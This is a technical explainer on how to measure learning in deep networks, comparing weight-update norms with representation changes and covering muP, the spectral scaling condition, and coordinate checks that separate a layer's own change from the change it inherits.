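# Tracking what a deep network learns: changes in representations versus changes in weights

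## Weight updates, hidden representations and the residual stream

A deep neural network is a chain of simple computations, and training repeatedly adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what each computation does. Teams that train large networks typically log the norms (sizes) of the weights, gradients and activations to judge whether a run is going well, according to *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025). If the log shows that the weights in the deeper layers, the ones nearest the output, hardly move, we can't conclude from that alone that those layers have stopped learning. A change in a layer's weights and a change in what the layer computes are different quantities, and either can be large while the other is small.

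A layer takes in a list of numbers (a vector), multiplies it by a rectangular grid of weights (a weight matrix), usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and hands the resulting vector to the next layer. The vector a layer produces for a given input is its hidden representation of that input, and the entries of the vector are activations. Training proceeds in steps. At each step the network processes a batch of examples, a loss function scores its errors, and the training program computes the gradient, the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest. A gradient step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction:

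θ_new = θ_old − η∇L

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. Adam and similar optimizers, the usual choice for language models, rescale the gradient before taking the step. Every so often the program also saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights, so that a crashed run can resume. A researcher can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value, as Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, but it is hard to know which of them to look at.

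Some software already assumes that a layer has finished learning when its updates become small. *GradES*, a method for fine-tuning language models (training them further on a narrower task), freezes a weight matrix, meaning it stops updating it, once the size of its gradient falls below a threshold. *GradES* (2025) reports that in models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, the method had frozen most of the matrices by step 1,400, about 40% of the way through training. AutoFreeze, an older method that *TimelyFreeze* (2026) uses as a baseline, compares how far a layer's weights moved in two successive intervals and freezes layers, starting from the input end, when the two distances are close. This is an odd test of convergence, because a layer whose weights moved far in both intervals passes as easily as one whose weights barely moved in either.

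*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more cautious approach than freezing layers. It keeps training every layer but leaves out of a checkpoint those whose weights have moved little since the last save. If a layer is wrongly left out, its restored copy will be slightly stale after a crash, and the system limits this by forcing a save once a layer's copy is 1,000 steps old. Freezing a layer that is still learning, by contrast, loses whatever it would have gone on to learn.

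### Measuring a weight update

The weight update of a matrix W is its change, ΔW, either over a single step, W_t − W_(t−1), or since a reference checkpoint s, W_t − W_s. In *Mechanism-Aligned Observability for Training Instability of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a moving reference, the weights a fixed number of steps earlier, because the raw matrix can consist mostly of its random starting values, which obscure recent changes from training.

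It matters whether a log contains one-step updates or accumulated updates. If a single weight alternately rises and falls by 0.01 for a thousand steps, its one-step update never shrinks, but its accumulated update, the net change from its starting value, is zero at the end. Sun and colleagues instead track the total distance travelled by adding up the absolute sizes of the steps, which gives 10 for this weight.

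Turning a matrix of changes into one number requires a norm. Three are in common use:

- The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
- The root-mean-square entry size is the Frobenius norm divided by the square root of the number of entries. It gives the size of a typical entry.
- The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector it multiplies.

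The table below gives all three for a small matrix and for two possible updates to it.

| Matrix (rows) | Frobenius | Root-mean-square entry | Spectral |
|---|---|---|---|
| W: (3, 0), (0, 4) | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Update A: (0.05, 0), (0, 0) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| Update B: (0.03, 0), (0, 0.04) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.04 |

Updates A and B have the same Frobenius norm and entry size, but they affect the layer's output differently depending on the input. For the input (1, 0), A shifts the output by 0.05 and B shifts it by 0.03. For the input (0, 1), A has no effect and B shifts the output by 0.04. The Frobenius norm of a two-by-two matrix is at most √2 times its spectral norm, but in a square matrix with 4,096 rows it can be as much as 64 times larger. The square of this ratio, called the stable rank, is roughly the number of directions a matrix uses. In *A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning*,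 Yang, Simon and Bernstein (2023) argue that the spectral norm is the better measure of distance between weight matrices, because matrices act on vectors and the spectral norm limits how much they can stretch them.

The relative weight update is the norm of the update divided by the norm of the matrix. Under the Frobenius norm it is 1% for both A and B. Lecture slides from IIT Kharagpur give the old rule of thumb that this ratio should be around 0.001 at each step. Updates in modern fine-tuning are far smaller, so by that rule the whole network would appear to have stalled. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned language models with a base threshold of 0.001 for their summed relative updates, most layers took roughly 200 steps to reach it, so a single step changed the weights by a few millionths of their size.

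Similar labels in training logs can also refer to different quantities. *The Order Is The Message* (2026) defines its update-to-weight ratio as the learning rate times the gradient norm, divided by the norm of the weights. This equals the relative weight update under plain gradient descent, but not under Adam, whose step is not the learning rate times the gradient. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which documents an auditable training run, plots the change in the logarithm of the weight norm per 1,000 steps, which misses updates that leave the norm unchanged. If W in the table changed to the matrix with rows (4, 0) and (0, 3), its Frobenius norm would still be 5 and the plotted rate would be zero, though the accumulated update would have a norm of about 1.41, or 28% of the norm of W.

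### Measuring a representation change

A representation change is the difference between a layer's hidden representations of the same input at two points in training. "The same input" is the important part. Each training step uses fresh data, so activations recorded during training differ from step to step even in a network whose weights stand still. The remedy is a probe set, a fixed collection of inputs that the researcher runs through every checkpoint. For each probe input x one computes

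Δh(x) = h_t(x) − h_s(x)

where h_t and h_s are the layer's outputs at checkpoints t and s. The norm of this vector divided by the norm of h_s(x), averaged over the probe set, gives a relative representation change. A language model produces one such vector for every token (a word or piece of a word), so the average runs over token positions too. Other summaries ignore the individual vectors and compare how two checkpoints arrange the whole probe set, as the similarity score CKA does.

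Logged activation norms can't replace a direct measurement of how representations change because, like the weight norms above, they miss changes in direction. Measuring those changes requires extra passes through the network, which people are reluctant to run during large-scale training. Huang and colleagues consider a monitor viable during training only if it doesn't require recomputing activations. Monitoring weight updates meets that condition, which probably explains much of its popularity. Researchers can measure changes in representations afterwards from saved checkpoints.

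The small matrix W also shows how the two measurements can differ. Given the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Update A changes this to (3.05, 4), a representation change of 1%. If W instead stays fixed but training changes an earlier layer so that this layer's input becomes (1.1, 1), the output becomes (3.3, 4), a change of 6% with no weight update in this layer. Δh includes both the change caused by a layer's own weight update and the change inherited from its inputs, and the norm of Δh does not separate them.

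### The residual stream

In a plain chain of layers, each layer's output replaces its input. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, work differently. An embedding first turns each token into a vector h_0. A series of blocks follows, alternating between attention blocks, which carry information from one token position to another, and feed-forward blocks, which process each position separately. Each block computes a vector from the current state and adds it to that state. After L blocks the state is

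h_L = h_0 + b_1 + b_2 + … + b_L

where b_l is the output of block l. The running sum is the residual stream, a term that comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, who describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and blocks affect one another only through what they add to it. A final matrix turns h_L into scores for the next token. One can cut the sum finer, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) does by giving every attention head (one of the parallel units inside an attention block) a term of its own.

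The phrase "how much block 30 changes the representation" is ambiguous in such a network. It can mean the residual increment b_30, which the block adds to the stream at one fixed checkpoint. This is a difference across depth, between the stream just before the block and just after it. The phrase can also mean how much that increment differs between two checkpoints, which is a difference across time. Only the difference across time reflects learning during that interval, because a block with random weights usually adds something to the stream even before training.

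Suppose the stream has length 100 when it reaches the block, and the block adds a vector of length 2 both at step 10,000 and at step 20,000. The increment is 2% of the stream each time. The change in the increment could be anything from 0, if the block adds the same vector as before, to 4, if it now adds the exact opposite. A block that adds a vector of length 50 at both checkpoints may likewise have learned nothing in between. Subtracting the sum at one checkpoint from the sum at another gives

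Δh_L = Δh_0 + Δb_1 + Δb_2 + … + Δb_L

so the representation change at the top of the network is the total of the changes in the increments, plus any change in the embedding. The size of the increments themselves appears nowhere in it. Each Δb_l, in turn, can come from new weights in block l or from a changed stream arriving at it.

### Lazy training and feature learning

There is a regime in which both measurements stay small while the network learns. If the weights move little enough, a network behaves almost like its linear approximation around the initial weights θ_0:

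f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ_0) + ∇f(x; θ_0) · (θ − θ_0)

Here f is the network's output and ∇f is its sensitivity to each weight at initialization. Training is called lazy when this approximation holds throughout. Simon and colleagues give the current account in a survey of deep learning theory. As the width of the network (the number of activations in each hidden layer) grows without limit under a standard scaling of the initial weights, the changes in the weights and hidden representations become negligible, but together they still change the output substantially. The survey also cites evidence that fine-tuning language models comes close to this limit.

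Feature learning is training in which hidden representations change by an amount that does not vanish as the network grows. Yang and colleagues make this precise by requiring that the typical entries of h, and of its change Δh after a gradient step, have sizes that do not depend on width. They grant that other researchers mean more by the term, such as the emergence of units with an interpretable function, but argue that any reasonable definition needs at least this much. Simon and colleagues agree on this minimum and list a formal definition of "features" among the field's open problems. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, call an individual layer "lazy" if its change approaches the change in its linear approximation as the network grows. This criterion does not depend on how large the changes are, so a layer can change noticeably and still count as lazy.

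### Three questions about a layer

A measurement may help determine whether a layer's representation changed, whether the layer's own weights caused the change, or whether the change matters for the output. A practitioner who logs small weight updates in the deep layers cannot answer any of these questions directly from those updates.

Representation change on a probe set shows whether a layer's output changed, but it is a poor guide to the cause. Dey and colleagues mention the degenerate case of a network in which only the first few layers train. The representations in all the later layers can still change, but only because their inputs change. Finding the cause requires varying the layer's weights and its inputs separately.

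Weights and representations can both change without affecting behaviour. Huang and colleagues give an example from mixture-of-experts models, in which a small router decides which sub-networks, or experts, handle each token. The router holds one weight vector per expert and scores each expert by taking the dot product of that vector and the token's representation. Adding the same vector to all the expert vectors shifts every score by the same amount, so the routing does not change, however large the added vector is. Elhage and colleagues note that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, also leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. A log of weight updates would show a large change in both cases, and a probe set would also show one in the rotated network. Determining whether a change matters therefore requires measuring its effect on the output, for instance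 by putting a layer's old weights back into the trained network and seeing how much the loss rises.

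## Wide networks: weights that barely move and features that do

As a network's hidden layers get wider, the relative weight update in the Frobenius norm can shrink towards zero while the hidden representations keep changing as much as before. Yang and colleagues show in their paper on the spectral condition that this happens because a gradient update acts most strongly on the inputs the layer actually receives. The shrinking ratio is the usual evidence for the common claim that the weights of very wide networks hardly move during training. Yang and colleagues accept the measurement but reject that conclusion.

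### Why an update lines up with its input

Take a layer that computes h = Wx, and train it on a single example. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to h, so that g_i is the rate at which the loss rises as output i rises. The weight in row i and column j multiplies x_j and adds the result to output i. Raising that weight by a tiny amount ε therefore raises output i by εx_j, and the loss by εg_i x_j. The gradient for this weight is g_i x_j, and the step for the whole matrix is

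ΔW = −η g xᵀ

where g xᵀ, the outer product, is the matrix with g_i x_j in row i and column j. Every row is a multiple of x, which makes this a rank-one matrix: it responds to only one direction of input. Applied to any vector z, it gives

ΔW z = −η g (x · z)

The length of this vector is η‖g‖ times the size of the dot product x · z. Among vectors z of a given length, the dot product is largest when z points along x, so the spectral norm of ΔW is η‖g‖‖x‖. Setting z = x then gives

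‖ΔW x‖ = η‖g‖‖x‖² = (spectral norm of ΔW) × ‖x‖

The update thus changes the output for the example that produced it as much as any matrix of this spectral norm could. The alignment for that example, the size of the actual change divided by the product of the norms, is exactly 1 at any width, as *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) also points out. For other inputs the change is smaller, in proportion to the cosine of their angle to x, and it is zero for an input perpendicular to x.

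The singular values of a weight matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal input directions. The largest is the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of their squares is the Frobenius norm. If a layer has 1,024 inputs and 1,024 outputs, and all the singular values of its weight matrix are 1, the matrix preserves the length of every input and its Frobenius norm is √1,024 = 32.

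A rank-one update with a spectral norm of 1 has only one nonzero singular value, so its Frobenius norm is also 1, and the relative weight update is 1/32, or about 3%. For an input x aligned with the update, the old output had length ‖x‖ and the update adds a vector of the same length, which is a 100% change. In a layer 16,384 wide, the relative weight update would be below 1%, but the output would still change by 100%.

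The 3% figure does describe the update's effect on some inputs. If inputs pointed in random directions, the root-mean-square change in the output would be exactly 1/32 of the output's length. If the update had the same Frobenius norm but 1,024 singular values of 1/32 each instead of a single one of 1, the change would be 1/32 for every input. The Frobenius ratio is misleading here because gradient descent built the update from the inputs, so their directions are not random relative to it.

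### The spectral scaling condition

Yang and colleagues turn this observation into a rule for training networks of any width. Their criterion for feature learning requires entry sizes that do not depend on width. A vector of n entries of typical size 1 has length √n, so a layer with n_in inputs and n_out outputs must turn a vector of length √n_in into one of length √n_out. This requires a stretch factor of √(n_out/n_in). The spectral scaling condition applies that factor to the weights and to each update:

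‖W‖ ∝ √(n_out/n_in) and ‖ΔW‖ ∝ √(n_out/n_in)

Both norms here are spectral norms, which give only the maximum factor by which a matrix can stretch an input. The argument therefore also needs the stretch of actual inputs to be comparable to that maximum. The rank-one calculation shows this for updates. For the initial weights, it follows from random matrix theory, since a square matrix of independent Gaussian entries stretches almost any fixed input by about half its spectral norm. If the norms are larger than the condition allows, training blows up as the network widens. The condition assumes a fixed depth, as *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) notes.

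The table below, adapted from the paper, shows how each norm scales with width n in a network that meets the condition, ignoring constant factors.

| Matrix | Stable rank | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm | Root-mean-square entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden weights, n × n | n | 1 | √n | 1/√n |
| Hidden update, n × n | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/n |
| Output weights, 1 × n | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Output update, 1 × n | 1 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1/n |

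In a hidden layer, the relative update stays constant in the spectral norm as the width n grows, but falls as 1/√n in both the Frobenius norm and entry size. The last two measures are always equal because a matrix and its update have the same number of entries. All three agree for a layer with a single output, because a matrix with one row has at most one nonzero singular value, which makes its spectral and Frobenius norms equal.

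The definition of stable rank gives a general conversion:

relative Frobenius update = relative spectral update × √(stable rank of ΔW / stable rank of W)

In the 1,024-wide example, this is 1 × √(1/1,024) = 1/32. The more directions the weights use compared with the update, the more a log of Frobenius norms understates the update.

### Batches and the rank of real updates

In practice, each training step averages the gradients of a batch of examples. The average of B rank-one matrices, one per example, can have rank B, so with large batches the update might spread over many directions and lose its alignment with individual inputs. Yang and colleagues tested this on three-layer networks with hidden layers 300 wide. They computed the middle layer's update for batches of different sizes from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

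The stable rank stayed below 10, out of a possible 300, even for large batches. The average alignment between the update and the layer's inputs did not fall substantially either, and both curves looked similar after training. The researchers traced the low rank to the layer's inputs x and the gradients g. Each had a low stable rank when stacked over a batch, so the examples shared a few dominant directions.

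The single-example argument extends to batches if we assume that the contributions of other examples do not cancel an example's own contribution and that the batch size stays fixed as the network widens. Extending it to many steps also assumes that updates do not cancel the existing weights and representations, and extending it to nonlinear networks assumes that the nonlinear function roughly preserves the size of its input. In the paper's checks on small networks, none of the relevant ratios decayed with width. With 200 images in the batch, though, an image's own contribution was only about 1/√200, or 7%, of the size of the whole update's effect on its representation, so most of the change came from the other images.

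The fixed batch size is the least realistic of these assumptions. *Extending μP* (Gupta, Ngom and colleagues, 2026) derives learning-rate rules for several newer optimizers from the spectral condition. It describes the fixed batch size as a limitation because larger models usually do best with larger batches, and it suggests tuning a small model at a fixed batch size, then correcting the learning rate when the batch grows. Alignment can also weaken late in training, which is a problem for language models in particular.

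Whether updates are low rank also depends on the optimizer. Muon, a recent optimizer for hidden layers, replaces the gradient with a matrix whose singular values are all nearly equal. *Musec* (2026) reports updates of near-full effective rank (a related count of directions) throughout a medium-sized language model trained with Muon. A square update of this kind changes the output by nearly the same proportion of the input's size, whatever the input's direction.

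*NuMuon* (2026) tracked the weights' stable rank during training with Muon and found that it settled at a small fraction of the maximum. When the update is high-rank and the weights are low-rank, the conversion formula gives a larger relative update in the Frobenius norm than in the spectral norm, so the Frobenius log overstates the change.

### An experiment across widths

Yang and colleagues then trained the same network at widths from 16 to 4,096 under both the maximal update parametrization (µP), which satisfies the spectral condition, and the neural tangent parametrization, the scaling used in the classic theory of lazy training. The two treat the middle weight matrix and the output weights as follows, where n is the width and η is a shared base learning rate of 0.1.

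| Setting | µP | Neural tangent parametrization |
|---|---|---|
| Initial spread of middle weights | √(2/n) | √(2/n) |
| Initial spread of output weights | √2/n | √(2/n) |
| Learning rate of middle weights | η | η/n |

Under the neural tangent parametrization, the output weights start √n times larger than under µP. The gradient passes back through these weights, so the gradient reaching the middle matrix is also √n times larger. But the middle matrix's learning rate is n times smaller, so its update is √n times smaller than under µP and vanishes as the network widens.

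The task was to separate 200 CIFAR-10 images into airplanes and automobiles. Each network had three weight matrices and trained for 10,000 steps on all the images at once, enough to bring the average training loss below 0.01 at every width. The researchers then compared the final network with the initial one, so the weight updates here are accumulated over the whole of training. They plotted four quantities against width:

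| Quantity | Under µP | Under the neural tangent parametrization | Conclusion from this quantity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative representation change, second layer | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n | Wide networks learn features only under µP |
| Relative update of the middle matrix, spectral norm | Roughly constant | Falls as 1/√n | Wide networks keep changing what the layer does only under µP |
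| Relative update of the middle matrix, Frobenius norm | Falls | Falls | The weights of wide networks stop moving under both |
| Alignment of the output weights with their inputs | Rises from about 1/√n to a constant | Stays at about 1/√n | The output weights line up with the features only under µP |

The conversion formula predicts that under µP the relative Frobenius update falls with width n as 1/√n, which is a 16-fold drop over the experiment's 256-fold range of widths. Someone who logged only that norm would conclude that the middle layer had learned a sixteenth as much in the widest µP network as in the narrowest, although the representations in both had changed by about the same proportion. Under the neural tangent parametrization, the formula predicts a steeper fall, 1/n. The two slopes would in principle distinguish the parametrizations, but finding a slope requires runs at several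 widths, and a practitioner usually has one run. The training loss would not help, since all the networks fitted their images.

The predictions held even though the theory covers only a number of steps that is small compared with the width, and these networks trained for more steps than the widest had units in a layer. The researchers write that the agreement surprised them. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the claim that a falling Frobenius ratio means vanishing feature learning. It is weaker evidence that the spectral norm would track representations equally well in a large language model, because it used a small classifier and the same 200-image batch at every width.

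### Whether lazy networks also learn features

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) argues that the hidden layers of a very wide lazy network do change during training, contrary to the usual reading of the neural tangent results. It agrees that the change in each activation vanishes as width grows, but argues that these changes add up across the layer to something that does not vanish.

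Their point about adding up is sound. Suppose the last hidden layer has 10,000 activations of typical size 1, and training shifts each of them by 0.01. Let the output weights also have size 0.01, and let every shift have the same sign as its weight. The output then moves by

10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1

which is about as large as the output was at initialization, when the terms had random signs and mostly cancelled. The representation, meanwhile, has moved by a vector of length 1 from a starting length of 100, a relative change of 1%. With a million activations, a relative change of 0.1% would have the same effect on the output.

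Whether such a shift counts as "feature learning" depends partly on the definition. It fails the criterion of Yang and colleagues because the change in each entry shrinks to zero as width grows. St-Arnaud and colleagues instead measure the absolute size of the whole layer's change, and by that measure a change of length 1 does not vanish. But lazy-training theory already predicts a change of roughly constant length, so finding one would not contradict the theory.

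Their measurements are inconclusive. They trained a two-layer network on part of text8, a standard text collection, and recorded how far the last hidden layer moved from its initial state. The average distance was 4.9 at width 10,000 and 10.6 at width 30,000. Dividing by the square root of the width gives a typical change per activation of 0.049 in the narrower network and 0.061 in the wider one. In a lazy network, the typical change should have fallen by a factor of √3, to about 0.028. The largest change in any single activation also rose, from 0.096 to 0.138.

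So the individual changes did not vanish in this experiment, which makes it a poor test of the combined effect of changes that do. The networks may not have been lazy. Two widths are too few to establish a trend, especially when the standard deviations are about a fifth of the averages. The reported distances are also not divided by the length of the initial representation.

St-Arnaud and colleagues also offer a proof that the inner product of two inputs' representations, a measure of how similarly the layer treats them, changes during training. The result sets no minimum on the size of this change relative to the inner product, which itself grows with width. They describe their setting as one where the last hidden layer has a finite width and only the other layers grow without limit, and standard theory allows the representation to change in that case too. The contrast between the two parametrizations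 in the width experiment remains, but the arithmetic is a good reason not to assume that a small representation change is unimportant.

### The coordinate check

µP has a practical use that made measurements of this kind routine. Under common default settings the best learning rate depends on the width of the network, and searching for it on a large model is expensive. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) demonstrated that under µP one can tune a narrow model and copy its settings to a wide one. In an image-classification experiment, the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten between widths 256 and 8,192 under the default settings and stayed stable under µP. For a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, the tuning took place on a 40-million-parameter version and cost 7% as much as training the full model.

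A mistake in the scaling rules ruins the transfer but may not cause an error message, so engineers run a coordinate check first. They train the network at several widths for a few steps, record the typical size of the activations and of their changes since initialization, and plot both against width. If µP is implemented correctly, the lines are roughly flat. A rising line suggests that updates will blow up in a wide model, and a falling line suggests that a layer will stop learning.

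*Tensor Programs V* gives the example of a transformer trained for four steps with Adam. Under the default settings, the changes in the output and attention scores grew with width after a single step, while the changes in the word embeddings did not. Lowering the overall learning rate would limit the changes in the scores but leave the embeddings of a wide model almost untrained. Under µP, the size of all three changes stayed roughly constant as width increased.

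The plots can be hard to interpret. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (2025) reports that plain activation changes can follow a misleading trend in narrow networks, with the correct trend appearing only at widths of about 4,000. In *The Spectral Maximal Update Parameterization in Theory and Practice*, Chickering (2025) reports that even a correct implementation gives lines that are not quite flat by the third step.

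Chickering also describes a bug that the check did expose. Adam divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus a small constant. Setting that constant too high made the activation changes fall as the fourth root of the width, an exponent the theory doesn't predict. The check compares widths at a given step and doesn't cover how sizes should change over training. *Towards a Principled Muon under μP* (2026) raises the same limit for the spectral condition, which µP guarantees across widths but not throughout a run.

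A more serious weakness is that a layer can meet the criterion of Yang and colleagues without learning anything, since even a network that trains only its first layer meets it. Chickering deliberately produced a similar failure by setting the hidden layers' learning rate to zero in a GPT-2-style language model. The coordinate check showed few problems, because the frozen layers' outputs still changed when their inputs did. Plotting the spectral norms of the weight updates revealed the fault immediately.

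The same weakness can hide a scaling error. In grouped-query attention, which many current language models use to save memory, several attention heads share one set of key and value weights. In *GQA-μP*, Chickering, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the usual µP rules to models with different amounts of sharing. The activation changes passed the coordinate check, yet the best learning rate still differed between models. The spectral norms of the updates clearly varied with the amount of sharing, which the rules did not account for.

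The spectral norm also has a weakness in these models. Sharing weights is equivalent to stacking r copies of a smaller weight matrix, and a stacked matrix stretches a few input directions far more than the rest. By the paper's formulas for random weights, the spectral norm is about 1 + √r times the stretch of a typical random input. This factor is about 2 without sharing and 4.5 when twelve heads share one set of weights. Chickering and colleagues therefore measure the initial size of the stacked matrix by its average stretch over random inputs.

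Another option is to apply the weight update to the layer's input and record the size of the result, ΔWx. *Activation-Keyed Momentum* (2026) does this in a coordinate check of a new optimizer, with five widths from 128 to 2,048, 20 training steps and five random seeds, and plots the result separately from the size of the activations. A frozen layer scores zero however much its input changes, and weight changes in directions that the input never takes do not affect the score.

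## Separating a layer's own learning from the change it inherits

A network with only its first layer trained still passes the feature-learning test of Yang and colleagues, because the later layers inherit the change in the first layer's output. The inherited change need not shrink with depth, since a random weight matrix stretches almost any vector by about the same factor. A 10% change in the second layer's input therefore produces a change of similar relative size in its output, and the same applies to each later layer.

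### The refined coordinate check

Take a layer with weights W_0 at a reference checkpoint (here, initialization) and W_t at step t. For one probe example, let x_0 and x_t be the layer's inputs at those two points. Let h be its pre-activation, the vector it computes before applying the nonlinear function. The change in h is W_t x_t − W_0 x_0. Subtracting and adding W_0 x_t gives

Δh = ΔW x_t + W_0 Δx

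where ΔW is the accumulated weight update and Δx is the change in the input. The equation is exact, however large the changes are. The first term is the layer's own change, and the second is its inherited change. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* calls them effective and propagating updates. Its refined coordinate check plots the size of each term against width, where the ordinary check plots only activations or their total change.

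Both terms have a concrete meaning. The own change is the difference that the new weights make to the layer's output, given the input it now receives. The inherited change is what the layer would have shown if its weights had stayed at W_0 while its inputs changed as they did. (If someone had really frozen the layer, the earlier layers would have trained somewhat differently.)

Suppose a network has two linear layers and receives the input (1, 1). The first layer starts as the identity matrix, so the second layer also receives (1, 1). The second layer's weights start with rows (3, 0) and (0, 4). Training raises the first layer's top-left weight from 1 to 1.2, which changes the second layer's input to (1.2, 1). The table compares a frozen second layer with one whose accumulated update has rows (−0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5).

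| Second layer | Frozen | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | (3, 4) | (3, 4) |
| Output after training | (3.6, 4) | (3, 4.5) |
| Own change, ΔW x_t | (0, 0) | (−0.6, 0.5) |
| Inherited change, W_0 Δx | (0.6, 0) | (0.6, 0) |
| Length of the total change | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The frozen layer's output changed by 12% of its original length and the trained layer's by 10%. The trained layer's own change, of length 0.78, partly cancelled the change it inherited. So comparing total changes isn't a reliable way to tell which of two layers learned more. The lengths of a layer's own change and its inherited change also don't add up to the length of the total, so it helps to record the angle between them as well as their lengths.

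### Cases where the total change misleads

The paper gives a real example of a layer whose own learning vanishes as the model widens, while its representations keep changing. In GPT-style transformers, a normalization layer rescales each token's vector to a standard size and then multiplies each entry by a trainable weight. The researchers trained such models with Adam, lowering the learning rate in inverse proportion to the width. In the last normalization layer, the activations and their changes looked independent of width. But the refined check showed that the change from the layer's own learning shrank towards zero as the models widened, and that the rest of the change came from earlier layers.

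The cause is the number of weights that contribute to each output. In a hidden layer of width n, each output sums n products of a weight and an input. Adam's updates are correlated with the inputs, so their contributions add up to roughly n times the effect of one weight, which cancels the 1/n in the learning rate. In a normalization layer, each output depends on a single multiplying weight, so nothing cancels the 1/n. The normalization layer's own change therefore shrinks 16-fold as the width grows from 256 to 4,096.

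A simpler experiment shows why the total change can follow a misleading trend in narrow networks. The researchers trained networks with three weight matrices on CIFAR-10 using plain gradient descent, with a learning rate proportional to 1/√n, where n is the width. The first layer's own change should then shrink as 1/n, while the middle layer's should stay constant. In narrow networks, the first layer still learns enough to distort the total change in the layers above it, but each layer's own change followed the predicted trend even at width 64.

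A layer's own change still depends on the rest of the network, because the gradient reaches it through the later layers. In a similar experiment with a learning rate that did not vary with width, the first layer's own change was around 0.1 and the middle layer's was around 0.01. When the researchers set the output weights to zero at the start, neither exceeded about 0.0001. The check shows which weights produced a change, but not why those weights received an update of that size.

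### Residual blocks and the cross term

A block in a transformer contains several matrices and nonlinear functions, so the matrix formula doesn't apply to it as a whole. The same idea works if we treat the block as a function b(θ, x) of its weights θ and the incoming residual stream x. The change in its increment is then

Δb = [b(θ_t, x_t) − b(θ_0, x_t)] + [b(θ_0, x_t) − b(θ_0, x_0)]

The first bracket is the own change and the second is the inherited change. For an attention block, x must include the stream at every token position the block reads. The residual connection also carries Δx past the block unaltered, so the stream leaving the block can be very different even if the block's increment hasn't changed.

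Suppose a block adds w × max(0, x − 1) to a one-dimensional stream. During training, w rises from 1 to 2 and x rises from 1 to 3. There are four combinations of old and new weights and inputs:

| Increment | Old input, x = 1 | New input, x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Old weight, w = 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New weight, w = 2 | 0 | 4 |

The increment changes from 0 to 4. By the formula above, the own change is 4 − 2 = 2, and the inherited change is 2 − 0 = 2. We could equally measure the effect of the new weight on the old input. The own change would then be 0, because the block outputs 0 on that input whatever its weight, and the inherited change would be 4. Both splits add up to 4. The stream leaving the block changes by 6, from 1 to 7, because it also carries the change of 2 in x.

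The disagreement comes from an interaction between the two changes. For a single matrix, multiplying everything out gives three terms:

Δh = ΔW x_0 + W_0 Δx + ΔW Δx

Yang and colleagues write the change in this form. The last term, the cross term, can be nonzero only if both the weights and the inputs have changed. The refined coordinate check counts it as part of the layer's own change, because it applies ΔW to the new input. If the cross term were counted as inherited instead, the layer's own change would be ΔW x_0 and its inherited change would be W_t Δx. In the two-layer example, this would reduce the length of the trained layer's own change from 0.78 to 0.71 and that of its inherited change from 0.6 to 0.5.

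Over one training step the choice rarely matters. If the weight update and the change in input would each shift the output by 1%, the cross term is usually about 0.01% of the output. Over a whole run the cross term can be as large as the other two terms, particularly if an earlier layer starts to produce a new feature and this layer learns to use it. Neither layer could have produced that result alone, so any formula for dividing the credit between them depends on a convention.

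The choice of convention depends on the question. Applying the old and new weights to the new input shows how much the layer's training matters to its output in the current network. Applying them to the old input shows how the layer's response to its original representations has changed. One can also average the two results or report the cross term separately. Any published figure for "own change" should state the convention and the reference checkpoint, since two careful people could otherwise report 0 and 2 for the same block.

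### Does a layer's update stay aligned with its inputs?

These measurements were developed partly to settle a dispute about learning rates. Under the standard parametrization, with the usual random initialization and one learning rate for all layers, the theory of very wide networks predicts that the largest stable learning rate shrinks as about 1/n, where n is the width. In practice, the best learning rate often shrinks only as about 1/√n. When width grows from 256 to 4,096, the theory implies a 16-fold reduction, but a 4-fold reduction often works best.

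The theoretical limit assumes that weight updates stay aligned with the layer's inputs. A dot product of n weights and n inputs grows as √n if the terms have unrelated signs and mostly cancel, but as n if they tend to have the same sign. In *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024) asked whether this assumption holds throughout training. If alignment is weak, the learning rate can be up to √n times larger, which would account for the whole gap. They trained tens of thousands of models, the largest with 26.8 billion parameters, and found that the usual alignment assumption would often have excluded the best rule for scaling the learning rate.

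That result shows that the rules are too restrictive in practice, but not that weak alignment is the reason. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* objects that Everett and colleagues measured the alignment of the full weight matrix W_t with its inputs, which mixes the update with the initial weights. For example, suppose a hidden layer is 1,024 wide, and its inputs have typical size 1, its initial weights 1/32 and the entries of its update 1/1,024. The random initial weights produce outputs of typical size √1,024 × 1/32 = 1. A fully aligned update produces outputs of the same size, 1,024 × 1/1,024 = 1.

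Root-mean-square alignment is the typical output divided by the product of the typical weight and the typical input. It is 32, or √n, for the initial weights and 1,024, or n, for the update. For the two together it is about 45 if their outputs are unrelated, because the initial weights account for nearly all of the typical entry size in the combined matrix. This combined alignment is √2 × √n at any width, so a trend fitted across widths would have an exponent of 1/2, the value for no alignment, even though the update is perfectly aligned.

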